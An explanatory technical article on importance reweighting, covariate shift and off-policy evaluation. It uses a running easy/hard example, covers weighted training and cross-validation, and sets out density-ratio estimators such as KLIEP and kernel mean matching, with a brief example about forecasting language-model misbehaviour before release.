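# Importance reweighting and off-policy evaluation under covariate shift

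## The problem and the reweighting identity

Importance reweighting is a statistical technique for estimating an average over one population using data from another. It weights each recorded case by how common that kind of case is in the population of interest, relative to the population that supplied the data. Off-policy evaluation is the related problem of estimating how well a decision rule would perform, using records that a different rule produced. Both apply when someone has tested one rule on one mix of cases and wants to know how another rule will do on a different mix.

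*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) considers recommender systems, where a firm has logs of what its current system showed to customers and wants to estimate the value of a replacement before any customer uses it. In medicine, the problem is often that patient populations differ. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift* (Kato, Uehara and Yasui, 2020) notes that the result of a randomised trial does not carry over directly to a population whose patients have different characteristics, which is usually called a lack of external validity.

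Safety testing of language models shows how much the mix of prompts can matter. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared two ways of forecasting how often a new OpenAI model would misbehave after release. One used prompts that staff had picked because they had made models misbehave before. The other took a uniform sample of recent real conversations and had the new model write the next reply. In the 13 cases where the real rate of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the uniform sample predicted the direction of the change 12 times. The hand-picked prompts did so 7 times, about what chance would give. Thirteen cases are not many, but a second comparison also suggests that the mix matters. When the team used the same procedure with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, its forecasts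 were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent traffic, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

OpenAI could deal with the problem by running the new model on the right inputs. Often that isn't possible, because the trial is over or the new rule is too risky to try on live cases. Reweighting is for situations like these, where only the old records are available.

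### Terms, and an example with two kinds of input

An *input* x is what the decision-maker can observe about a case before acting, such as a patient's age and history. An *action* a is what the decision-maker then does, and the *reward* y is a number that measures how well it turned out. A *policy* assigns a probability to each available action for each input. If a policy always leads to the same action for a given input, that action has probability 1.

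The *source distribution* p(x) describes the inputs in the recorded data, and the *target distribution* q(x) describes the inputs on which we want to know the performance. The *logging policy* π₀ chose the recorded actions, and the *target policy* π is the one we want to evaluate. (Kato and colleagues, like many others, call them the behaviour policy and the evaluation policy.) The *policy value* is defined only for a given input distribution. It is the expected reward when inputs are drawn from that distribution and the policy chooses the actions.

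Suppose that inputs come in two kinds, easy and hard, and that there are two actions, a and b. In the source, 80% of inputs are easy and 20% are hard. In the target, 40% are easy and 60% are hard. The mean rewards, which one can read as success rates, are these:

| | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| Easy input | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Hard input | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The logging policy tossed a fair coin between a and b on every input. The target policy takes a on easy inputs and b on hard ones, which is the better choice each time. On easy inputs the logging policy therefore earns (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8 on average, and on hard inputs (0.2 + 0.5)/2 = 0.35. The target policy earns 0.9 and 0.5. Averaging over the two mixes gives four policy values:

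| | Source (80% easy) | Target (40% easy) |
|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.71 | 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.53 |
| Target policy | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 | 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66 |

The plain average of the logged rewards estimates 0.71, but the quantity we need, the new policy's average reward on the new mix of inputs, is 0.66. The new policy does better than the old one on both easy and hard inputs, and the average falls only because the new mix contains more hard inputs. Someone who compared the old records with the results after a switch might wrongly conclude that the new policy was a mistake.

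### Two assumptions

*Introduction and Problem Formulation*, the opening chapter of Sugiyama and Kawanabe's textbook on the subject, notes that if nothing connects the two sets of data, nothing about the second can be learned from the first. Reweighting relies on a connection called *covariate shift* ("covariate" is the statistician's word for an input variable), in which p and q differ but the distribution of the outcome given the input, and given the action if there is one, stays the same. In the example, the proportions of easy and hard inputs change but the table of mean rewards does not.

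Reweighting inputs does not correct for a change in the outcome given the input. If action b succeeded on 50% of hard inputs in the source population but only 30% in the target population, the table of rewards would have changed. Giving the old hard cases more weight would still produce an estimate of 50% for hard inputs instead of 30%.

The second assumption, *overlap*, is that every input and action that can occur in the target situation can also occur in the recorded data. This means that p(x) is above zero wherever q(x) is, and that the logging policy gives some probability to every action the target policy might take. The textbook chapter assumes slightly more, that the ratio q(x)/p(x) is bounded. Kato and colleagues also assume upper bounds on both this ratio and the ratio of action probabilities.

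Overlap holds in the example because both kinds of input appear in the source and the coin gives each action a probability of one half. If the logging policy had always chosen a on hard inputs, the log would contain no cases of b on hard inputs, and reweighting could not make up for the missing data. Some questions necessarily violate overlap. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) treats the date as part of the input, and no log contains data from next month, so the ratio does not exist.

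### The identity

The *density ratio* r(x) = q(x)/p(x) measures how many times as common an input is in the target as in the source. In the example it is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for easy inputs and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for hard ones, so each easy record should count as half a case and each hard record as three cases.

Let ℓ(x, y) be a *loss*, a number that measures how bad an outcome or a prediction was. The claim is that the source average of r(x) times the loss equals the target average of the loss. Write the source average as a sum over inputs and cancel:

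$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[r(x)\,\ell(x,y)\big] = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x,y)\mid x\big]$$

$$= \sum_x q(x)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x,y)\mid x\big] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ell(x,y)\big].$$

For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum. The overlap assumption allows the division by p(x), and the covariate shift assumption guarantees that the average loss at a given input, the last factor in the first line, is the same in both populations. If it differed, the second line would mix target proportions with source outcomes.

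The argument holds for any loss. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, use the same cancellation to prove that importance-weighted cross-validation is almost unbiased, and they note that the proof covers any loss, including the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The proof also covers any model and any way of fitting it. The argument also works with a reward in place of the loss. Setting the loss to 1 everywhere shows that the weights must average 1 over the source. In the example, 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.

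In practice, we estimate the expectation on the left by averaging over n recorded cases, with each case's value multiplied by its r. For the rewards in the example, this gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.35 = 0.53 on average. This is the value of the *logging* policy on the target inputs, because r corrects for the change in inputs but not for a change in policy.

The same correction applies to test scores, even though there are no actions to choose. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) defines a deployment-weighted score for a language model by weighting each benchmark question by its type's share of expected use divided by that type's share of the benchmark. A model that answered 80% of easy questions and 35% of hard ones correctly would score 0.71 on a benchmark with the source mix and 0.53 after reweighting to the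 target mix, without answering any new questions. The paper works out the theory of this score, but its experiments concern a different estimator, of accuracy within each type of question.

### Correcting for the policy as well

Actions take the same treatment. The *policy ratio* w(a, x) = π(a | x)/π₀(a | x) is the target policy's probability of action a at input x, divided by the logging policy's. The product r(x) × w(a, x) is the *combined weight*. Write f(a, x) for the mean reward of action a at input x. The records arise by drawing an input from p and then an action from π₀, so the average of the weighted rewards is

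$$\mathbb{E}_{p,\pi_0}\big[r(x)\,w(a,x)\,y\big] = \sum_{x,a} p(x)\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,f(a,x)$$

$$= \sum_{x,a} q(x)\,\pi(a\mid x)\,f(a,x),$$

which is the value of the target policy on the target inputs. Two cancellations have replaced one. Kato and colleagues write the estimator in just this form, as the average over the historical data of r times w times the reward.

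In the example the target policy picks its preferred action with probability 1 where the coin gave it 1/2, so w is 2 for that action and 0 for the other. The log then breaks into four cells:

| Cell | Share of log | r | w | Combined weight | Mean reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, a | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Easy, b | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Hard, a | 0.1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
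| Hard, b | 0.1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

Each contribution is the share times the combined weight times the mean reward, and the contributions add up to 0.66. This is the correct value for the target policy on the target mix of inputs, computed from the log without running that policy.

Each ratio makes only one correction. With r alone, the estimate converges to 0.53, as above. With w alone, as in standard off-policy evaluation, it converges to 0.82, the target policy's value on the *old* inputs. More data of the same kind would only make this wrong estimate more precise. Kato and colleagues make the general point that, under covariate shift, the standard methods do not converge to the value on the new population.

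In the table, half of the log receives a weight of zero, and the hard inputs on which the coin picked b make up one tenth of the log but carry 60% of the total weight. A few lucky or unlucky outcomes among those inputs can therefore move the whole estimate, even though it is right on average.

### From survey sampling to covariate shift

Reweighting predates its current terminology. *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (Zhao, 2026) traces the idea to Hansen and Hurwitz, who suggested in 1943 that if a survey is less likely to reach a certain type of unit, each unit of that type that it does reach should count for more. *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) gave the idea its standard form. For a population of N units with outcomes Y₁ to Y_N, in which unit i enters the sample with known probability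 πᵢ (a sampling probability here, not a policy), the estimator sums Yᵢ/πᵢ over the sampled units and divides by N. This gives an unbiased estimate of the population mean because unit i contributes Yᵢ/πᵢ with probability πᵢ and zero otherwise, which averages to Yᵢ.

Inverse probability weights equal the density ratio up to a constant factor. Suppose a target population has 400 easy cases and 600 hard ones, and a process records each easy case with probability 0.6 and each hard one with probability 0.1. It will record about 240 easy cases and 60 hard ones, which is the 80/20 source mix of the example. The inverse probabilities are 1/0.6 and 1/0.1. Multiplying both by the overall probability of being recorded, 300/1,000, gives the density ratios, 0.5 and 3.

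In simulation, *importance sampling* approximates an average under one distribution using random draws from another. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008) identifies it as the same idea as Horvitz and Thompson's.

Hidetoshi Shimodaira named covariate shift in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). He studied how to fit a statistical model when the observed inputs follow a different distribution from the one in the whole population, as can happen in sample surveys. He showed that if the model has the wrong form, the best weight in large samples is r(x), the population density of the input divided by its density in the observations. He derived this from what he called the importance sampling identity. If the model has the right form, equal weights are best, so the case for weighting depends on the model when fitting but not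 when evaluating. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that an unbiased estimate of the target loss generally needs the weights even where finding the best predictor may not.

The weights are harder to obtain for logged data than for surveys. Horvitz and Thompson knew the probabilities from the survey's design. As Kato and colleagues observe, experimenters in a randomised trial also know w exactly, because they set the treatment probabilities. But nobody designed the difference between the trial's patients and those at another hospital, so r has to be estimated by comparing a sample of inputs from each population.

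## Training and validating predictors on reweighted samples

The same weights can go into the fitting of a *predictor*, a function g that takes an input and returns a guess at its outcome. Most fitting methods search a *model class* G, such as all straight lines, for the predictor with the lowest average loss on the recorded cases. This is empirical risk minimisation. If the predictor will serve the target population, the natural change is to multiply each case's loss by its density ratio:

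$$\hat g = \arg\min_{g\in G}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x_i)\,\ell\big(g(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

One computes r for every recorded case and uses the values as case weights in the usual fitting routine. The method needs no outcomes from the target population. By the reweighting identity, the weighted average loss of any given g is an unbiased estimate of its loss on target inputs. Sugiyama and colleagues note that the weighted fit converges to the best predictor in G for the target, even if no predictor in G matches the truth.

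### When the weights change the fit

Suppose we want to predict the logging policy's reward in the running example, using squared loss. If G contains only constants, the best fit to the original inputs is the unweighted average of the rewards, 0.71, and the best fit to the reweighted inputs is the weighted average, 0.53.

Now let the predictor take one value on easy inputs and another on hard ones. Every easy record has weight 0.5, and multiplying all their losses by 0.5 does not change which value fits them best. The same is true of the hard records, which all have weight 3. The fitted values are therefore 0.8 on easy inputs and 0.35 on hard ones, with or without weights.

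Shimodaira's result in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* is the general version of this contrast. A model is *well specified* if some setting of its parameters gives the true distribution of outcomes at every input, and *misspecified* if none does. The result concerns *maximum likelihood*, which picks the parameters that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short argument for why a well-specified model needs no weights. Let θ* be the true parameter value. At any single input x,

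$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_{\theta}(y\mid x)\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\ \ge\ 0,$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that is never negative. So θ* does at least as well as any other value at each input separately, and it must then do at least as well on any mix of inputs. A misspecified model has no such value. It has to accept errors somewhere, and the mix of inputs in the data decides where.

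When the model is correct, the weights only add noise. Suppose that easy and hard inputs both had a mean reward of 0.6, so a constant predictor was correct. The plain and weighted averages would both converge to 0.6, but the weighted average would have twice the variance, because its variance is multiplied by the average squared weight, 0.8 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 3² = 2. Weighting would therefore reduce precision as much as discarding half of the logged samples, without correcting any bias.

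Shimodaira compared weighted fits only with one another, and only for large samples. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, removed both limits. They proved that, for a broad range of well-specified models, no method of any kind has a better worst-case error than unweighted maximum likelihood, up to a constant factor. The excess loss on the target shrinks in proportion to

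$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)}{n},$$

where the two matrices measure how much information about the parameters an average target case and an average source case carry. For the predictor with one value per kind of input, the numerator is just the sum of the two density ratios, 0.5 + 3 = 3.5. With no shift it would be 2. The shift therefore still does damage, because the log has few hard cases from which to learn the hard value, and weights cannot supply more of them. For misspecified models, Ge and colleagues found that weighted likelihood is the optimal choice in certain worst cases, provided that the density ratio is bounded.

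Researchers disagree about whether real models are well specified. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models come close because they have so many parameters, while Sugiyama and colleagues assume that any model in practical use is somewhat wrong. A slightly wrong model does little harm if the gap between the best fit for the source and the best fit for the target is small compared with the noise that the weights would add.

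That noise also depends on which inputs go into the weights. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case where inputs have many coordinates but only one affects a yes-or-no outcome. The target distribution tilts each coordinate towards high or low values by an amount τ between −1 and 1, and the model is a constant. Without weights, the excess loss never falls to zero, however much data there is. With weights based on all coordinates, it falls in proportion to 1/n, but each irrelevant coordinate multiplies it by 1 + τ²/3. At τ = 0.9 the factor is 1.27, so ten irrelevant coordinates would make the excess loss about eleven times as large. Weights based on the relevant coordinate alone remove the same bias without this increase. The case is stylised, but it suggests leaving out of the weights any input that has no bearing on the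 outcome.

### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Someone who doesn't know whether the weights will help can fit the predictor both ways and compare. The usual tool for such comparisons is *cross-validation*, which tests each candidate on cases left out of its fitting. Under covariate shift the left-out cases come from the source too, so the ordinary version picks the best candidate for the wrong population. Sugiyama and colleagues changed one step of it:

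1. Divide the recorded cases at random into k parts.
2. For each part, fit the candidate on the other k − 1 parts.
3. Compute the loss on every case in the part left out, and multiply it by that case's density ratio.
4. Average these weighted losses, and choose the candidate with the lowest average.

Weighting the validation errors can change which classifier is selected. Suppose 80% of source inputs are easy and the rest are hard. One classifier gets 5% of easy inputs and 40% of hard inputs wrong, and a second gets 15% and 20% wrong. Their error rates on the source data are 12% and 16%, so ordinary cross-validation selects the first. With a weight of 0.5 on easy inputs and 3 on hard inputs, the rates become 26% and 18%, so weighted cross-validation selects the second.

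The method is "almost unbiased". When it leaves out one case at a time, the predictor tested on case j was trained without that case, so the reweighting identity applies to it as it would to any fixed function. The expected score is therefore exactly the target loss of a predictor trained on n − 1 cases, whereas the final predictor is trained on n. With 150 cases the difference is trivial. The proof assumes that the density ratios are known, and it covers only the average score. As Sugiyama and colleagues point out, a score can be right on average and still vary so much that the wrong candidate is chosen.

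One experiment compared ordinary and importance-weighted cross-validation on a misspecified model, a straight line fitted to 150 noisy points from a curve. The training inputs were centred on 1 and the test inputs on 2. Each method chose one of eleven powers, from 0 (no weighting) to 1 (full weighting), to which the importance weights were raised before fitting. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) explains that smaller powers give more stable fits that lie closer to the unweighted one. Over 1,000 repetitions, the mean test error was 0.356 when ordinary cross-validation chose the power and 0.077 when the weighted version did. Choosing the power by the test error itself, which is impossible in practice, gave 0.069.

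The gains were smaller on real data. The team applied the method to 14 sets of recordings of electrical brain activity from five people, using a linear classifier to predict which of two movements a person intended. The training and test recordings came from different sessions. Compared with the unweighted classifier, the weighted procedure made fewer errors on five sets, more on one and the same number on eight. Its largest improvement was a drop in the error rate from 22.5% to 17.5%. It did better than ordinary cross-validation on three sets and worse on none. Nobody can be sure that only the inputs changed between sessions, so the experiment tests whether the method is useful more than whether the theory holds.

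### Flexible models

Shimodaira's analysis covered models with a fixed set of parameters. Many theorems suggest that *nonparametric* methods, whose flexibility grows with the amount of data, avoid misspecification altogether. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) report in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* that earlier work had shown that the nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case using the most similar recorded ones, reaches the best possible rate of convergence without weights. There are similar results for *kernel ridge regression*, which fits a smooth function while penalising roughness.

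But those theorems assume that the true function belongs to the class. A method that fits smooth functions is misspecified if the truth has a jump. Gogolashvili and colleagues analysed kernel ridge regression without this assumption. They proved that the fit converges to the function in the class that is closest to the truth, where the weights determine how much the error at each input counts. If the truth is in the class, it is the closest function under any weights. Otherwise, the unweighted fit converges to the best approximation for the source, and only weighting by the density ratio gives the best one for the target. This extends Shimodaira's distinction to flexible models. More flexibility reduces the approximation error, so the choice of weights matters less.

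Even a correct nonparametric model can gain from weights if the shift is severe. Ge and colleagues describe earlier results for kernel ridge regression when the true function is in the model class. If the density ratio is bounded, the unweighted fit is optimal with a well-chosen roughness penalty. If the ratio is unbounded but has a finite second moment, the method known to be optimal uses weights and caps the largest ones.

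### Neural networks

Neural networks are often flexible enough to fit every training case perfectly, even those whose outcomes are partly luck. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) tested how weights affect such a model. They trained an image-recognition network on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs for 1,000 *epochs* (passes through the training data). They weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 and measured the share of test images the network classified as dogs. Because the weights were based on labels and were not density ratios for inputs, the experiment imitates a change in how common each class is, not covariate shift.

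Early in training, the share of "dog" predictions followed the weights. The effect then faded, and for most weight ratios the final network was indistinguishable from an unweighted one. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that shared a weighting and differed only in their random starting values. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first uses majority votes over nine runs, which smooths out chance differences. Still, a very large change in the weights seems to have affected the predicted labels about as little as a change of random seed.

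The effect of the weights took a long time to fade. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, and the more extreme weightings needed over 100 epochs to settle, compared with the three or four for which people usually train BERT on such a task. *L2 regularisation*, a penalty on the sum of the squared parameters, restored part of the effect of the weights, but *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Discarding cases from one class also had a lasting effect where weighting had none.

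Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained the pattern. Say that a case has *margin* m if it lies on the correct side of the decision boundary with a score of m. The usual classification losses behave like e⁻ᵐ once m is large, and a weight w then does very little:

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln w)}.$$

A weight of 256 has the same effect as lowering the margin by ln 256, or about 5.5. Once a network separates the classes, it can keep reducing its loss by scaling up its parameters, which scales up every margin. The margins grow without limit, so the 5.5 becomes negligible. For linear classifiers on separable data, Xu and colleagues proved that training with any bounded weights leads to the same boundary, which leaves the widest gap between the classes. Their bound on the remaining distance to that boundary shrinks as 1/log t, where t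 is the number of training steps. Halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps, which fits how slowly the effect of the weights faded in the experiments. Strong L2 regularisation and early stopping preserve some of that effect by keeping the parameters from growing, but dropout does not prevent this growth. Xu and colleagues caution that restoring the influence of the weights does not necessarily improve predictions on new cases.

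Weights can change how quickly a model learns different classes even when they do not change the final fit. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples of each of two digits and 10 examples of each of two others. Under the standard loss, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. They also analysed a simplified model in which the time to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the training labels. Distinctions among common classes are stronger by a factor of roughly the square root of the imbalance ratio, about 3.2 here. Suitable weights cancel that advantage, though weighted and unweighted training end at the same fit.

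Many networks never reach the stage at which weights stop mattering. One common repair for a biased network is to retrain only its last layer, which has too few parameters to fit every case. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, showed that weights work there but that the textbook value is too small. Let m now be the share of the rarer class, and δ the number of features entering the last layer divided by the number of retraining cases. For squared loss and normally distributed features, the weight on the rarer class that equalises the two error rates is

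$$\frac{1-m}{m}+\left(\frac{1-m}{m}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2m-\delta}.$$

The first term is the usual ratio of class shares, which is also the relative density ratio for a target where both classes are equally common. If the rarer class makes up 20% of cases, this ratio is 4. With δ = 0.2, the formula gives a weight of 7. Once δ reaches 0.4, no finite weight equalises the errors. In tests on photographs, the best weight also rose with δ. So even where weights affect training, the density ratio is not always the best weight.

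The largest demonstration that weights can alter a finished network comes from language models. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens (pieces of words), with seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Doubling the weight on the mathematics loss, with the same data, raised the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 27.67 to 38.59. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose slightly, from 31.40 to 32.27. Each figure comes from a single run, but a gain of almost 11 points is hard to attribute to chance. The 2019 finding depends on the loss nearing zero, which does not happen here because text is never fully predictable and this kind of training stops long before that point. Li and colleagues treat the weights, which are not density ratios, as a way to set how large a step the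 model takes on each kind of text.

There is less direct evidence on neural networks under covariate shift. Vo and Truong (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, reproduced the fading effect and then changed the proportions of cats to dogs and cars to trucks within the broader classes "animal" and "vehicle". Weights made no difference, but every version of the network scored about 50%, no better than guessing, so the test could hardly have detected a benefit. Jiao and colleagues estimated actual density ratios on six small datasets and used flattened versions of them as weights. Compared with an unweighted network that used the same learned features, weights based on all the original inputs raised accuracy on three datasets, left it unchanged on two and lowered it on one, from 84.8% to 81.6%. Weights computed from the learned features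 did best on all six and reached 91.1% on the dataset where the input-based weights had lowered accuracy, which agrees with their theoretical point about irrelevant inputs. The method had no such advantage with networks already trained on a large image collection, and it did worse than every rival on three of four target sets.

These findings about neural networks all concern training. Weighted evaluation of a fixed model works the same way however the model was fitted. It does need held-out data, because a network that fits its training data perfectly has zero error on that data under any weights.

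## Estimating the density ratio from two samples

Usually p and q are unknown, and we have only a sample of n source inputs x₁, …, xₙ and a sample of m target inputs x′₁, …, x′ₘ. This step doesn't use outcomes, so the target inputs can come from cases that nobody has acted on yet.

If there are only a few kinds of input, we can estimate the density ratio by counting. With 1,000 inputs from each population in the running example, we would expect 200 hard inputs in the source sample and 600 in the target sample, and 600/200 gives the ratio of 3. Counting fails when inputs are medical histories or prompts, because hardly any two are the same. We then have to use data from similar inputs to estimate the ratio for any one input.

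The obvious method is to estimate p and q separately and divide. Each can be estimated with, for example, a *kernel density estimate*, which puts a small smooth bump on each sampled point and adds up the bumps. This approach works reasonably well with one or two coordinates but not with twenty. Cutting each of twenty coordinates in half gives over a million cells, and a sample of 100 leaves almost all of them empty. Where the estimate of p is close to zero, dividing by it produces a very large ratio.

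Estimating the two densities separately is also harder than estimating their ratio requires. In *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues simulated normally distributed inputs whose first coordinate had mean 0 in the source and 1 in the target, while all other coordinates had the same distribution in both. Those other coordinates cancel, so the true ratio is exp(x₁ − ½) however many there are, but separate estimation still has to model all of them in both densities. With 100 source and 1,000 target inputs, the error in the ratio obtained by dividing the density estimates rose sharply as the number of coordinates grew from 1 to 20. Methods that estimate the ratio directly tended to have smaller errors when their settings were well chosen.

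### Kernel mean matching

The reweighting identity holds for any feature φ of the input, so the source average of r(x)φ(x) equals the target average of φ(x). *Kernel mean matching* turns this into an estimator. It gives each source input a weight βᵢ and chooses the weights so that a large set of weighted source averages comes as close as possible to the target averages:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \Big\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \beta_i\,\Phi(x_i)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\Phi(x'_j)\Big\|^2,\qquad 0\le\beta_i\le B,\quad \Big|\frac1n\sum_i\beta_i-1\Big|\le\varepsilon.$$

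Here Φ(x) is the list of features, B caps the weights, and ε is a tolerance. The list can be infinitely long, because expanding the square leaves only products of the form Φ(x)·Φ(x′). A *kernel* k(x, x′) computes such a product directly and measures how similar the two inputs are. The usual choice, the Gaussian kernel, is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by its *width*. One computes the similarities among the source inputs and between source and target inputs, then solves a standard quadratic optimisation problem.

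In the running example, suppose the features are two indicators, one for easy inputs and one for hard inputs. The objective is then (0.8β_easy − 0.4)² + (0.2β_hard − 0.6)², which is zero when β_easy = 0.5 and β_hard = 3.

The kernel width is hard to choose. If it is very small, no two inputs count as similar, the objective reduces to the sum of the squared weights, and the solution is to weight every case equally. Ordinary cross-validation of the final predictor can't identify the right width under covariate shift, and the importance-weighted version requires the same weights that are being estimated. The weights can't be tested on held-out inputs either, because the original method produces weights only for the source inputs it was given.

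### KLIEP

The *Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure*, or KLIEP, avoids this problem by fitting a function that one can evaluate anywhere. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues wrote the ratio as a sum of Gaussian bumps around centres c₁, …, c_b, with non-negative coefficients:

$$\hat r(x)=\sum_{l=1}^{b}\alpha_l\,k(x,c_l),\qquad \alpha_l\ge 0.$$

Multiplying this function by p gives an estimate of q. KLIEP makes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to that estimate as small as possible, and the divergence splits into two parts:

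$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\hat r p)=\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\Big]-\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log\hat r(x)\big].$$

The first part does not depend on the coefficients. It is therefore enough to maximise the average of log r̂ over the target sample, and no density appears in the calculation. Doubling r̂ everywhere would always raise that average, so a constraint has to fix its scale, namely that r̂ must average 1 over the source sample. The procedure is as follows:

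1. Pick up to 100 target inputs at random as centres. The ratio tends to be large where target inputs are common, so that is where the function needs detail.
2. Move the coefficients a small step in the direction that raises the average of log r̂.
3. Set negative coefficients to zero and rescale so that the source average is 1. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.
4. Do this for several kernel widths, leaving out part of the target sample each time, and keep the width with the highest average of log r̂ on the inputs left out.

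Step 4 splits only the target sample, so it works even when recorded cases are scarce, as long as target inputs are plentiful. Every local maximum of the optimisation problem is also a global maximum. In the running example, the method maximises 0.4 log r_easy + 0.6 log r_hard subject to 0.8r_easy + 0.2r_hard = 1, and the solution is again r_easy = 0.5 and r_hard = 3.

KLIEP is used in cases that its theory doesn't cover. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) proved in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* that with a fixed set of bumps, the estimate approaches the best available one at the usual rate of 1/√n, and slightly more slowly when the bumps are centred on the sampled points. The proof assumes that the true ratio lies between two positive constants, but the ratio exp(x₁ − ½) from the simulation above gets arbitrarily close to zero and grows without limit.

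### Least-squares importance fitting

Another way to judge a fitted ratio is by its average squared distance from the true one over the source. That seems to require knowing the true ratio, but expanding the square removes the difficulty:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[(\hat r-r)^2\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[\hat r^2\big]-\mathbb{E}_p\big[r\,\hat r\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[r^2\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_p\big[\hat r^2\big]-\mathbb{E}_q\big[\hat r\big]+\text{constant}.$$

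The last step applies the reweighting identity again, which leaves a source average and a target average that we can estimate. This distance matters because the bias that a wrong ratio causes in a weighted loss is at most the root-mean-square error of the ratio times the root-mean-square loss (Enabe and Provasi, 2026, *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*).

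Suppose r̂ is a weighted sum of features, r̂(x) = Σ αₗφₗ(x). The objective is then quadratic in the coefficients, and its minimum has a formula:

$$\hat\alpha=(H+\lambda I)^{-1}h.$$

The matrix H holds the source averages of the products φₖφₗ, the vector h holds the target averages of the features, and λ sets the penalty on large coefficients. In the kernel version, the features are again Gaussian bumps. *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation* (Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama, 2009) showed that the leave-one-out cross-validation score also has a closed form, so trying many widths and penalties takes little computation.

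The closed-form estimate can be negative and need not average 1. One can set negative values to zero, but the penalty also distorts the weights. In the running example, H has 0.8 and 0.2 on its diagonal and h is (0.4, 0.6). Without a penalty, the weights are 0.5 for easy inputs and 3 for hard ones. With λ = 0.1, they become 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 and 0.6/0.3 = 2. The penalty reduces the hard weight by a third but the easy weight by only about 11%, because hard inputs are rare in the source and so have a small entry in H.

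### A classifier that tells source from target

The fourth method needs only ordinary classification software. Put the two samples together, label each input by the sample it came from, and train a classifier to predict the label. At a given x, the true probability that an input came from the target sample is

$$P(\text{target}\mid x)=\frac{m\,q(x)}{m\,q(x)+n\,p(x)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad r(x)=\frac{n}{m}\cdot\frac{P(\text{target}\mid x)}{1-P(\text{target}\mid x)}.$$

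The density ratio is the odds that an input came from the target sample, corrected for the sizes of the two samples. With 1,000 inputs from each population, the pool contains 800 hard inputs, 600 of them from the target, so the probability is 3/4 and the odds are 3. Of the 1,200 easy inputs, 400 are from the target, so the probability is 1/3 and the odds are 0.5. If the source sample had 4,000 inputs instead, the odds for hard inputs would be 600 to 800, or 0.75, and multiplying by 4,000/1,000 would bring the ratio back to 3.

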